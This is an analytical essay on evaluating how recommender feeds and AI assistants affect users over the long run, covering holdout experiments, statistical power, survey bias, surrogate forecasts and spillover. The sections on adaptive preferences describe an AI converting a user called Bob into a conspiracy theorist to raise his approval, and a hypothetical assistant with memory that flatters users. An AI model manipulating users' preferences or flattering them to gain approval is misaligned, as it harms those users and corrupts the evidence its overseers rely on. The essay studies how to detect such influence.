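The drawback was that partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed showed people fewer tweets from the other side. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. It also did not differ significantly from the algorithm's feed in how it made readers feel about either side. People can therefore approve of the tweets in a feed that still leaves them thinking worse of their opponents, and a survey about individual tweets would not reveal this.

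Changing how ties were broken partly avoided this drawback. Many tweets had equal scores, and when the researchers favoured the less hostile tweet instead of choosing at random, hostility fell a great deal without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side. A real platform might do better still, because the simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also reacted to each tweet separately, so the study can't show whether any change in their views of opponents lasted.

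Recent evidence from X supports this. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values 715 American users said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts users followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republicans' figure was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people, especially Democrats, reply to posts that offend their values, and that the algorithm learns from these replies to show them more such posts. They have not tested this experimentally, and their data on individual users' likes, reposts and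 replies came from only 149 people.

### When influence produces its own approval

Both studies judge the algorithm by what people say they want. But if a feed leads people to enjoy angry posts, they will eventually rate those posts highly.

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, contains the classic statement of this problem. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster calls a preference that has adjusted to the available options in this way an adaptive preference. The preface to the 2016 edition considers the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt without end and anything one does will satisfy them. Every system would then pass a survey that asks users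 whether they approve of how it affected them.

How much approval reveals depends on how often manipulated people approve. Let *m* be the share of users whom a system has manipulated, *a* the share of those people who approve, and *b* the share of everyone else who approve. The probability that someone who approves has been manipulated is

m·a / (m·a + (1 − m)·b)

Suppose that 20% of affected users were manipulated, the rest were honestly helped, and 90% of those who were helped approve of how they were affected. If only 30% of the manipulated users approve, the probability that a user who approves was manipulated falls from 20% to 8%, so approval is fairly reassuring. If 90% of them approve, the probability stays at 20% and researchers learn nothing from approval. If all of the manipulated users approve but only 70% of those who were helped do, the probability rises to 26%.

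Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that an AI can have an incentive to produce approval of this kind. In one of their examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob initially values seeing them at −100. Once he believes in them, he values seeing them at +100. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at each of *H* steps, and each step counts as he judges it at the time, the total is

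−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

If inaction counts as zero, this is positive whenever *H* is three or more. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction from moment to moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. If the final Bob judges everything, even the first step counts as +100, so one step is enough to make converting him worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues call judging by the final self a "carte blanche" for influence, and the final self answers a survey of retrospective endorsement.

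#### Why later approval still counts

People also recognise real learning by approving of it later. A student may resent a compulsory statistics course and be glad of it two years later. She approves because the course changed what she values, but nobody would say her teachers manipulated her. She couldn't have given informed approval beforehand, because she did not yet know what the course would help her understand.

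The numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish the student's case from Bob's. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can sometimes make the influence on Bob seem desirable. Bob's figures could also describe the student's education, if −100 is how much she dislikes her first lecture and +100 is how much she values the later ones.

One response is to let people judge for themselves. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and uses the person's own appraisal to identify the worthy ones. But that appraisal may have adapted too. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn, 2011) instead looks at how the preference arose. It argues that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because the influence behind them is covert, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference.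 By contrast, someone who deliberately tries to change their own preferences may become more autonomous.

Colburn's view suggests a practical test, which is to tell people how they came to change and see whether they still approve. The student would still approve. The fox would find it hard to keep believing the grapes were sour once he saw that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them.

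Asking users whether they approve isn't a conclusive test. Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works. They also warn that a recommender could change the standards by which people judge their own preferences, although these standards are usually more stable than the preferences. They suggest a system could ask for consent before it changes someone, much as film ratings warn viewers. The system would then have to predict the change.

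### Who should judge a change

Suppose a company gives its assistant a memory but withholds it from a random group of users for a year. At the end, 45% of users with the memory feature say they would take a personal problem to the assistant before their family, compared with 25% of the holdout, so memory raised the share by 20 points. Further experiments suggest this happened because the assistant gave better advice as it learned about users' lives and because it tended to side with them in family quarrels.

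The company then describes this change to random samples of users and asks whether they would welcome it in themselves. The answers, like the rest of the case, are invented:

| Who judges | Share who approve |
|---|---|
| Users before they get memory | 30% |
| Users after a year with memory | 80% |
| Holdout members after a year without it | 35% |
| Users after a year with memory, once they know both reasons | 50% |

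Users who do not yet have the memory feature can judge its effects without having been influenced by it. The company has to ask them before the launch, because people who try to recall a year later what they would have thought may answer from their present views. But users who have never had the better advice may reject something they would rightly come to value. Carroll and colleagues also show that a user's earlier preferences can be a poor guide for an AI. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns what he wants, serving those preferences means keeping him a conspiracy theorist. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so an AI that served only his original ambition would make him miserable.

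If an ordinary survey of retrospective endorsement found that 80% of users approved of how a year of using an AI with memory had affected them, that result alone would be consistent with both good advice and successful flattery.

Holdout members show roughly how users would have judged the change after a year without memory. The 45-point gap between users with memory (80%) and holdout members (35%) is therefore an effect of memory on approval itself. Users with memory may have learned something or been persuaded to approve, and holdout members may be wary of what they haven't tried. Carroll and colleagues consider a standard based on this kind of judgment, but note that using it would mean forgoing any improvement beyond what would have happened anyway.

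Users who know the reasons can consider both the value of the advice and the effect of the flattery. Their approval is 30 points lower, so many users' approval seems to depend on not knowing how the change came about. However, people might disapprove of almost anything a company admits doing to them. To check, the company could tell another random group only about the better advice. If approval fell just as far in that group, the flattery would not explain the drop.

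Asking users whether they approve has two weaknesses. First, the company has to know why people changed, which the holdout alone can't show, and it has to describe the reasons honestly. Second, the influence may have been so thorough that people still approve of it. If Bob were told that an AI had made him a conspiracy theorist, he might be grateful because he now believes the theories.

Even so, the informed later self is probably the best single judge, because no one else has both lived with the change and learned its cause. The holdout is the best check on that judgement. Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule that permits influence only if every self a person could become would prefer it to having no AI. They find that in some cases, including Bob's, the rule permits only inaction. Agreement between judges is therefore more useful as evidence than as a requirement. If all four groups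 had approved, the company would have had much less reason to suspect manipulation. Because they did not, the assistant's habit of siding with users deserves a closer look.

### Combining change and approval

Researchers can interpret users' approval alongside the treatment effect. In the table below, users "approve" of a change if most of them still welcome it after learning how it happened. If the outcome did not change, users can only be judging the posts, the conversations or the time they spent.

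| | Users approve | Users disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome changed | This supports learning or welcome help over manipulation. The support is weak if holdout members reject the same change, because the system may have produced the approval. | This is the strongest evidence of manipulation in the table, but not proof. An assistant that displaced friends just by being useful could give the same result. |
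| The outcome did not detectably change | There is no sign of manipulation on this outcome. A failed attempt would look the same, as would effects that cancel out. | This gives little support for manipulation on this outcome. Users may regret the time or dislike the content. They may also have noticed a change that nobody measured, so researchers should ask for their reasons and add the outcome to the next survey. |

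## How small an effect can be detected, and at what cost

When a survey finds no change in an outcome, the system may have had no effect, or too few people may have answered for researchers to detect one. The number of answers needed rises steeply as effects get smaller.

Take two equal groups of *n* people, one with the system and one in the holdout, and measure the outcome in standard deviations. Chance makes the gap between the two averages vary from one experiment to the next, typically by √(2/n), which is its standard error. Researchers usually call a gap significant if it lies more than z₁ = 1.96 standard errors from zero, so that chance alone would produce one only 5% of the time. If the true effect δ sat exactly on that threshold, the estimate would pass it only half the time. For the estimate to pass 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors further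 out:

δ = (z₁ + z₂) √(2/n)

Solving for *n* gives the size of each group:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

An effect a third as large therefore needs nine times as many people.

A company needs fewer survey answers from the holdout if it collects many more from users outside it. With *h* answers from the holdout and *c* from everyone else, the standard error is √(1/h + 1/c). When *c* is very large, 1/c is close to zero and the required *h* falls to about 7.85/δ², half the earlier figure. Users who don't answer the survey don't count toward *c*.

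| True effect | Answers per group, equal groups | Answers from the holdout, very large comparison group | Invitations per group, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 785 | 280,000 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 8,700 | 3.2 million |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 78,500 | 28 million |

The last column assumes that about 0.55% of the people selected answer the main question, as in Facebook's no-ads survey. At that rate, detecting a 0.01 SD effect with equal groups would require a holdout about twice the size of Facebook's. An assistant with 100 million users and a 1% holdout would get about 5,500 holdout answers, so a study could detect effects no smaller than 0.04 SD.

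Some of this loss is avoidable. Only 13% of the people Facebook selected saw the invitation during the two weeks of the survey, and 4.3% of those who saw it answered. If everyone selected saw the invitation and 4.3% answered, 400,000 invitations per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.03 SD.

Surveying the same people before the experiment also reduces the sample needed, because researchers can then adjust for much of the variation between people. If answers before and after correlate at *r*, the required number of people is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 6,300 people per group instead of 17,400. A company can do this only if it surveys both groups before it launches the feature.

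### Five new feeds on three platforms

Researchers outside the platforms have to find their own participants, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They tested five ways of re-ranking feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Three came from a competition for designs that might improve relations between political opponents, and the team chose the other two.

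Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted posts before they appeared and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned a new selection or order. One ranker moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and a second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets. The control group's posts also went through the server and came back unchanged after the same delay, so a slow feed could not reveal a participant's group.

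Most of the people the researchers approached never reached the final survey:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Started the screening questionnaire | about 255,000 |
| Qualified | about 91,000 |
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey | 3,739 |

Recruitment cost more than $400,000, or about $107 for each final survey, and over 80% of that was spent finding people rather than paying them for answers. At that price, two equal groups large enough to detect an effect of 0.03 SD without a baseline would cost about $3.7 million. Even with that money, it might not be possible to recruit enough people, because the team says it essentially saturated the American market-research industry for a few weeks.

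#### What the experiment could detect

Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD (standard error 0.012, 95% confidence interval about 0.003 to 0.051). The study could detect an effect this small with so few final surveys partly because it compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones.

Even so, its minimum detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.012 = 0.034 SD, which is larger than the effect it found. If the true effect is 0.027 SD, an experiment like this one would miss it about four times in ten. When experiments with such limited power find a significant effect, they tend to overstate it, because most underestimates don't reach significance.

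The researchers had also registered ten primary outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance. A strict correction for ten tests would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%, and the fall in polarisation, with a p-value of about 2%, would no longer be significant. The 0.038 SD worsening in an index of people's experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing something bad for the world, would still be significant.

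Stray and colleagues also report that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They compare the size of this change with two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarisation. On its own, this result narrowly misses statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

The result is more believable because all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and two similar experiments by other teams found reductions of 2.1 and 0.96 points on the same scale. The rankers probably reduced polarisation a little, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the study could not establish which ranker worked best.

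The experiment detected no effect on wellbeing (estimate −0.003 SD, confidence interval about −0.040 to 0.034). The interval makes a large effect unlikely, but wellbeing could have changed by as much as polarisation did without the study detecting it.

### When an effect of 0.03 SD matters

Nobody would notice a change of 0.03 SD in their own life, but it can still have a large total effect across a large population. Suppose 10% of users score above some threshold for severe loneliness, and a system makes everyone 0.03 SD lonelier. If scores follow a bell curve, the share above the threshold rises to about 10.5%. Among 100 million users, about half a million more people would be severely lonely. The same average change could also come from a larger harm to a few people.

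How long the effect lasts matters too. Stray and colleagues note that one-off interventions against polarisation, such as conversations and quizzes, reduce it by 5.4 points on average, but they doubt that those effects last. A feed can keep affecting people for as long as they use it. Stray and colleagues also expect a larger effect if a platform adopted their algorithms, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what politicians and journalists chose to post. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

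If a company can remove a 0.03 SD harm by changing a setting, it should probably do so even if the evidence is imperfect. Removing a feature that helps people in other ways would require better evidence.

The smaller the effect, the more careful researchers need to be about bias. A bias of 0.02 SD hardly matters when the effect is 0.3 SD, but it could account for most of an effect of 0.03 SD. Larger samples reduce chance error but not bias.

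### When the people who answer are different

Suppose a system lowers life satisfaction by 0.1 SD in half of its users and does nothing to the rest. The true average effect is −0.05 SD. If the affected half answer the survey at a rate of 2% and the others at 3%, affected people make up only two-fifths of the answers, and the survey shows

(2 × −0.1 + 3 × 0) / (2 + 3) = −0.04 SD

The survey has missed a fifth of the harm, and a hundred times as many invitations would give the same answer more precisely.

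Missing answers can also make a system appear to have an effect when it has none. For example, half of all users might score one standard deviation above average on loneliness and half one below, whether or not they have the system. In the holdout, both halves answer the survey at a rate of 3%. Among people with the system, the lonelier half answer at 2.8% and the other half still answer at 3%. The system would then appear to reduce loneliness by 0.034 SD, although it has no effect on loneliness. The overall response rates would be 3.0% and 2.9%, a much smaller gap than between the 3.1% and 2.4% in Facebook's survey.

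#### Attrition

People who leave partway through cause the same problem, and it matters when they leave. Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who removed the extension within a week, nearly half of those who installed it. This should not have biased the comparison between groups, because everyone saw the platform's ordinary ranking for at least the first 14 days, so nobody could have left that early because of a new ranker. However, the results describe only people who kept the extension beyond the first week.

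Later losses are riskier because the new feeds may have affected who dropped out. Among the people analysed, 53.4% of the control group completed at least one of the two later surveys. The figure for everyone else was 0.3 percentage points higher, a difference well within chance. The researchers also checked whether the new feeds changed which kinds of people answered, by characteristics such as education, party and earlier polarisation, and found no sign of it. Neither check can rule out differences in something the researchers didn't measure. For example, the new feeds might have upset some people enough to quit while pleasing an equal number of others enough to stay.

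#### Weighting

Weighting gives more influence to the kinds of people who answer less often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated each Facebook user's chance of being selected for their survey, of starting it once selected and of answering the main question once they had started. The weight is one divided by the product of the three:

weight = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

In the life-satisfaction example, people in the affected half would get a weight of 1/0.02 = 50 and the others a weight of 1/0.03 ≈ 33, which restores the correct answer of −0.05 SD. But this works only if the company knows which users are in which half.

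#### Bounds

Researchers can also work out how much the missing answers could affect the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this for people who might have left Facebook because of ads. They added imaginary long-standing users to the no-ads group until the two groups' median tenure was equal, and assigned all of them either the lowest or the highest valuation of Facebook. The difference between the groups was still not significant. This check covers people who had left, but not those who stayed and ignored the survey.

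If one group answers the survey more often than the other, researchers can use trimming to bound the effect on people who would have answered in either group. They estimate the effect twice, once after removing the surplus respondents from the top of that group's scores and once after removing them from the bottom, and the two estimates are the bounds. The method assumes that being in that group made nobody less willing to answer.

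In the Facebook survey, the surplus is 23% of the no-ads answers. For an outcome that follows a bell curve, the limits would lie about 0.39 SD either side of the estimate, which is 13 times an effect of 0.03 SD. With the 0.3-point gap in the re-ranking experiment, the limits would lie only about 0.016 SD either side. For very small effects, similar response rates in the two groups may matter more than a high response rate in either.

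### What a holdout costs the company and its users

Facebook's holdout of 14.5 million people who see no newsfeed ads could cost the company up to $46 million a month, or about $550 million a year, based on worldwide average revenue of $3.18 per user per month. The real loss is smaller because these users still see some ads elsewhere on Facebook.

Most holdouts should hurt the business far less. If a feature raises the number of daily users by 2.5%, as badging eventually did at Pinterest, withholding it from 1% of people lowers that number by about 0.025%. People in the holdout are also harder to use in other tests, which matters to large platforms because they run 10,000 or more experiments a year.

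Holdouts also require engineering work. O'Reilly's *Understanding the Cost of Long-Term Holdbacks* warns that teams easily make mistakes when they maintain several versions of a product. Spotify advises against holdouts for bug fixes and small interface changes, since these rarely justify the work. None of these sources estimates what the engineering costs. For an AI assistant, the cost could include running last year's model for a small group, along with the hardware it needs.

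Experiments also need to run long enough for effects to develop. Sigerson and colleagues report that changes to social media ranking take about a month to reach half of their long-run effect on daily use. Other effects take longer. In an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, changing the number of ads could have more than twice the effect after one year as after two months. Effects on loneliness and political beliefs could be slower still, and a company may have replaced the product by the time it can measure them.

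#### Who bears the risk

If the feature is good, users in the holdout miss out on it. This matters little for a new badge, but delaying a better response to users in a crisis could be dangerous, and a company should not withhold that improvement to get a better estimate.

If the feature is harmful, the people at risk are usually outside the holdout. They would have had the feature even without the experiment, but waiting a year for a precise answer could prolong their exposure. A company can reduce this risk by surveying both groups every few months and deciding beforehand how much harm would end the experiment. It would then need a stricter statistical threshold for each survey, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely.

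Sometimes the holdout group is the one exposed to possible harm. In its "minimal integrity holdout", Facebook gave people a feed ranked with fewer quality terms for two years, although it had reason to think this feed was worse. The experiment did provide valuable information about long-run use.

Studies differ widely in how they handle consent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that no ethics board reviewed the no-ads study. Stray and colleagues had approval from a university board and informed consent from every participant. Partly because they asked for consent, only 3.7% of the people who completed their screening questionnaire entered the analysis. Of those, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

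A company could ask users to take part in long-term comparisons, then randomly assign only those who agree. The two groups would still be comparable, although the results might not apply to people who refused. Users wouldn't need to know which group they were in.

### Predicting long-run effects from short ones

Companies try to avoid the wait by predicting long-run effects from early signs, which statisticians call surrogate outcomes. The simplest surrogate is the early effect on the same outcome. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks agreed with those made after two months 95% of the time. But *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that predictions from 14 days of data identified only 79% or 65% (the study gives both figures) of the changes that had a significant positive effect at day 63. A safety team would worry about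 missing harms in the same way, because overall agreement can be high even when the method misses many of the few changes that matter.

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* tests a more elaborate method on two experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. The researchers recorded five measures of how people used the platform's search function each week, including the main outcome, the number of days on which someone searched. In simplified form, they fitted an equation for each group that predicts one week's measures from the week before:

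Sₜ₊₁ = a + B Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the list of measures in week *t*, and *a* and *B* are numbers estimated from the first few weeks. The researchers put the last observed week's measures into the equation to predict the next week's, then use that prediction to predict the week after, and so on. The predicted effect in any later week is the difference between the two groups' predictions.

The first experiment gave 1.3 million users either the usual search page or one with shortcuts to small apps they had recently used. From two weeks of data, the method predicted an effect of 1.347 in week seven, close to the actual 1.278. The second experiment showed trending topics to half of 3.6 million users for 20 weeks. The effect showed no clear decline for seven weeks, then fell steadily, and WeChat decided not to launch the feature. The method predicted the decline, but the predictions in the main results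 used at least eight to ten weeks of data. A company that stopped the experiment after two weeks, as many do, might well have launched the feature.

Across both experiments, the method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts. It was also noisier, and in five of the six comparisons in the main results, its mean squared error was higher than that of a forecast that assumed the early effect would continue.

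#### How a new channel breaks the prediction

The method assumes that the feature affects later outcomes only through the measures the researchers recorded, and that the relationship between one week and the next stays the same.

The first assumption fails when a feature affects users through a new channel. Suppose a company has found in past experiments that each extra ten minutes a day with its assistant makes people 0.02 SD lonelier after a year. It then adds a memory feature, which doesn't change how long people use the assistant but leads them to confide in it instead of in their friends. Because minutes of use did not change, the company would forecast no effect on loneliness, even if the true effect were 0.05 SD.

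The WeChat researchers tried to test how much such omissions matter by adding an artificial influence to the treated group's outcome and hiding it from the method. The predictions held up well when the influence was small. But the researchers drew the influence from a bell curve centred on zero, so it raised some people's outcomes and lowered others' without changing the average. The test therefore reveals little about a hidden channel that pushes most people in the same direction.

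Sigerson and colleagues give an example of how a company can break the relationship between short-term and long-term activity. If people active on day seven tend to be active on day 60, a team might send a notification every seven days. This would raise activity on day seven but might do nothing for long-term use. Workshop participants also warned that surrogates learned from one kind of change, such as notifications, can mislead when applied to another, such as ranking. The confidence intervals don't reveal this because they account for chance error but not the possibility that the model is wrong.

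For this reason, the workshop concluded that companies can't validate a surrogate without at least some long experiments. These experiments can also help find unlisted channels. Suppose a company forecasts no effect on loneliness, but a year-long holdout shows that people with the memory feature became 0.05 SD lonelier. If chance and missing answers can't explain the gap, the company has evidence that the feature affects people in a way its model leaves out.

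## Influence that a holdout does not reveal

A year-long holdout can also show no difference even when a system has greatly changed its users. The influence may have reached the holdout group by another route, the effects on different users may cancel out, or the effects may appear in an outcome or at a time that the study did not cover.

### When other people pass the effect on

Someone without an AI assistant may still have friends who now take their problems to one and call her less. Let τ be the effect on a user of living in a world where everyone has the system, compared with a world where nobody does. If people in the holdout receive a share *s* of that effect through friends, news or culture, the measured difference is

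τ − sτ = (1 − s)τ

With a true effect of 0.20 SD and s = 0.6, a study would find an effect of 0.08 SD. A larger sample would only make that estimate more precise, not bring it closer to 0.20.

The share can even exceed one, which reverses the sign of the result. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, and tied the answers to real payments. The averages for current users depended on who else would leave:

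| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have asked other participants at the university to leave for money | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| The student and all other participants at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user wanted money to quit the platform while others stayed, but would have paid to get everybody off it, themselves included. When asked why they still used it, people who felt this way most often cited fear of missing out. For TikTok, the two amounts averaged $55 and $24, which implies that going without it while everyone else has it is $79 worse than a world in which nobody has it.

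A holdout member is in much the same position as a student who leaves a platform while others stay. A holdout would therefore show TikTok to be worth $55 to its users, although its existence costs them $24. In the formula, *s* is 79/24, or about 3.3, and (1 − 3.3) × (−$24) is about $55. The survey of Facebook's ad-free users also covered only leaving alone, so its valuations have the same limitation.

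These figures are students' own valuations and don't measure changes in their wellbeing. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in a deactivation. Instagram participants thought the collective deactivation had only about a 45% chance of going ahead, but those who thought it more likely put an even more negative value on the platform. Students put a clearly positive value on navigation apps when asked about a collective deactivation, so they did not simply want to get rid of any app. People who don't use the platforms disliked them more, and including them raises the average payment for a collective deactivation to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*).

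*Minimax-Optimal Static Estimators under Interference* (Delarue and Lobel, 2026) gives an example in which comparing users with non-users makes a harmful system look beneficial. Five friends each score 1 when none of them has the system. Each friend who gets it lowers everyone else's score by 0.5 but not their own. If two friends have it, they each score 0.5, while the other three lose 0.5 twice and score 0. Users score 0.5 more than non-users whenever some, but not all, of the friends have the system. Yet if all five have it, everyone scores −1, two points lower than if nobody did.

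Delarue and Lobel prove that when people influence each other this strongly and the two groups are of equal size, no fixed weighting of the groups' outcomes has a smaller worst-case error than always guessing zero. When the groups are very unequal in size, they suggest estimating outcomes from the larger group and using assumptions to put limits on the rest. This suits the usual holdout, where the 99% of users who have the system show what happens when nearly everyone has it, but the other 1% may reveal little about what would happen if nobody did.

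#### Assigning whole communities

Researchers can reduce spillover by giving a system to some communities and withholding it from others, so that most of a person's friends are in the same group as that person. Facebook's spread through American colleges came close to this, although Facebook did not choose the colleges at random.

A trial in Bradford, England, does use random assignment. According to *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in the ISRCTN register of clinical trials, the researchers plan to assign 30 to 36 school year groups with about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. For six weeks, an app will limit pupils in half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it at night. The other half will install the same app without the limits. Each school will have both kinds of year group, so some spillover between siblings and friends in different years is still possible.

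Assigning whole year groups also makes the estimate less precise, because pupils in the same year group resemble each other. If a share ρ of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups and each has *m* pupils, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many pupils as one that assigns them individually. With 36 year groups of 125 pupils and ρ = 0.02, the factor is 3.5, so 4,500 pupils provide about as much information as 1,300 assigned individually.

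A company can also launch a feature region by region in random order, as it could with schools, or vary the share of people who get the feature in each region. If it launches to 90% of people in some towns and to nobody in others, the people without the feature in the 90% towns differ from people in the other towns only because of spillover, so comparing the two groups gives an estimate of sτ. Neither design captures influence that passes through national news or culture, since that reaches every region.

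### When the system learns from both groups

Software can also carry an effect into the holdout. Platforms usually train their recommenders on everyone's clicks. If a new feature changes what most users click on, the recommender learns from those clicks and changes the holdout's feed too. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

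*A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) shows the mechanism in a simulation. Five recommenders had to learn which of 11 items people click on most. Some always showed the item that looked best so far, while others also tried less promising items to learn more about them. When all five learned from pooled data, the ones that never experimented did very well because they could use what the others found. When each learned only from its own data, a recommender that experimented came first, and another rose from last place to second. The simulation is deliberately simple, and Jeunen does not claim that the error is this large on real platforms.

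Brennan and colleagues studied a real platform that promoted recently published content in some countries and not in others. Engagement with recent content also rose in the countries without the promotion, and it rose more where people's viewing overlapped with that of the promoted countries. This would be expected if the recommender had learned from data in the promoted countries and applied the same patterns in the others. But the researchers only compared countries before and during the test, and they acknowledge that this is not rigorous proof.

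An assistant can have the same problem. If a company withholds memory from 1% of users but trains its next model on everyone's ratings, and users with memory rate flattering answers higher, the new model will flatter users in the holdout as well. The comparison will then miss part of memory's effect.

The people who make content also adapt. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a new thumbnail format on the gaming platform Roblox that had no significant effect in tests before launch but a positive one afterwards. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators redesigned their images once the format was public, and that the recommender then promoted what worked. They report no effect sizes, and something else may have changed at launch. If they are right, a small test group uses a new system while creators and the recommender are still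 adapted to the old one. A holdout has the opposite problem, because its members keep using the old version after creators and the recommender have adapted to the new one.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* studies a Chinese video platform that boosted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use stayed higher for weeks afterwards, apparently because the recommender had learned that people liked celebrity content. The recommender may have applied this to the control group too, so the paper treats its estimates as lower bounds. It argues that this spillover was limited, partly because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and so supplied little of the training data. That argument does not apply to a 1% holdout, where the other 99% of users supply nearly all the training data.

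#### Separating the data

One remedy is to train the holdout's recommender only on the holdout's own data. But a recommender that learns from 1% of users will probably be poor, and the study would then partly measure the effect of poor recommendations. Brennan and colleagues describe a design that avoids this by comparing two small groups of equal size, each with a recommender that learns only from its own group, and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. Both recommenders then have equally little data, but the result may not hold for a recommender that learns from all users.

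Other remedies also have drawbacks. Dividing the items as well as the users reduced the bias most in one set of simulations by Brennan and colleagues, but it leaves people with less to choose from. Assigning whole countries to groups keeps the full range of items, but it makes estimates less precise and allows some leakage where tastes overlap. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighting the pooled data so that each model is trained as if all of it had come from its own group, which works only if the company can estimate the weights accurately. Complete isolation would remove the problem, but *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that it is often infeasible.

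### When the holdout uses a rival

People in one company's holdout can still use another company's assistant. If a share *r* of them use a rival assistant with the same effect τ, the difference between the groups shrinks from τ to (1 − *r*)τ. With *r* = 0.7, an effect of 0.10 SD would appear as 0.03 SD.

That smaller figure roughly estimates how people would be affected if a company withdrew its own assistant, since many would switch to a rival. It is a poor estimate of how assistants in general affect people. It may mislead even about the company's own withdrawal, because people choose differently when everybody has to leave. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more under a proposed American ban on TikTok than if they alone deactivated TikTok.

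Researchers should still count holdout members who use a rival assistant as part of the holdout, just as they keep people who switch off a ranked feed in their original group. They can survey both groups about assistant use, then divide the measured difference in outcomes by the difference in the share of people who use any assistant. If everyone in the main group uses an assistant and 70% of the holdout does, a measured difference of 0.03 SD gives an estimated effect of 0.03 / (1.00 − 0.70) = 0.10 SD, provided that the rivals have the same effect and there is no spillover.

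Zhao and colleagues blocked the rivals, which is more reliable, but participants have to agree to it and researchers have to decide what counts as a rival. In the Bradford trial, the limits will cover apps such as TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram but not messaging apps such as WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. If pupils move their conversations to group chats, and group chats affect their anxiety as much as Instagram does, the trial could find little effect.

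### When effects cancel out

An average can be close to zero while a minority suffers badly. If 10% of users lose 0.5 SD of life satisfaction and the other 90% gain 0.05 SD, the average effect is

0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.005 SD

Detecting an effect that small would take about 630,000 answers per group. If the researchers knew beforehand who the 10% were, they would need only about 63 answers from them in each group, or 630 answers per group overall.

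Researchers have to define subgroups with information from before the experiment, such as age or earlier loneliness, because the system may have affected any characteristic measured later. Braghieri and colleagues predicted how susceptible each student was to mental illness from characteristics that Facebook could not change, such as gender and age. Facebook's arrival did the most harm to the students with the highest predicted risk, who also became more likely to report a depression diagnosis and antidepressant use.

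Searching for an affected subgroup after seeing the results is much less reliable. If a system has no effect on anyone and researchers test 20 separate subgroups at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing each subgroup at the 0.25% level would lower the total risk to about 5% but miss more real effects. A company with plenty of survey answers can search freely for affected subgroups in a random half of them, then test those subgroups in the other half.

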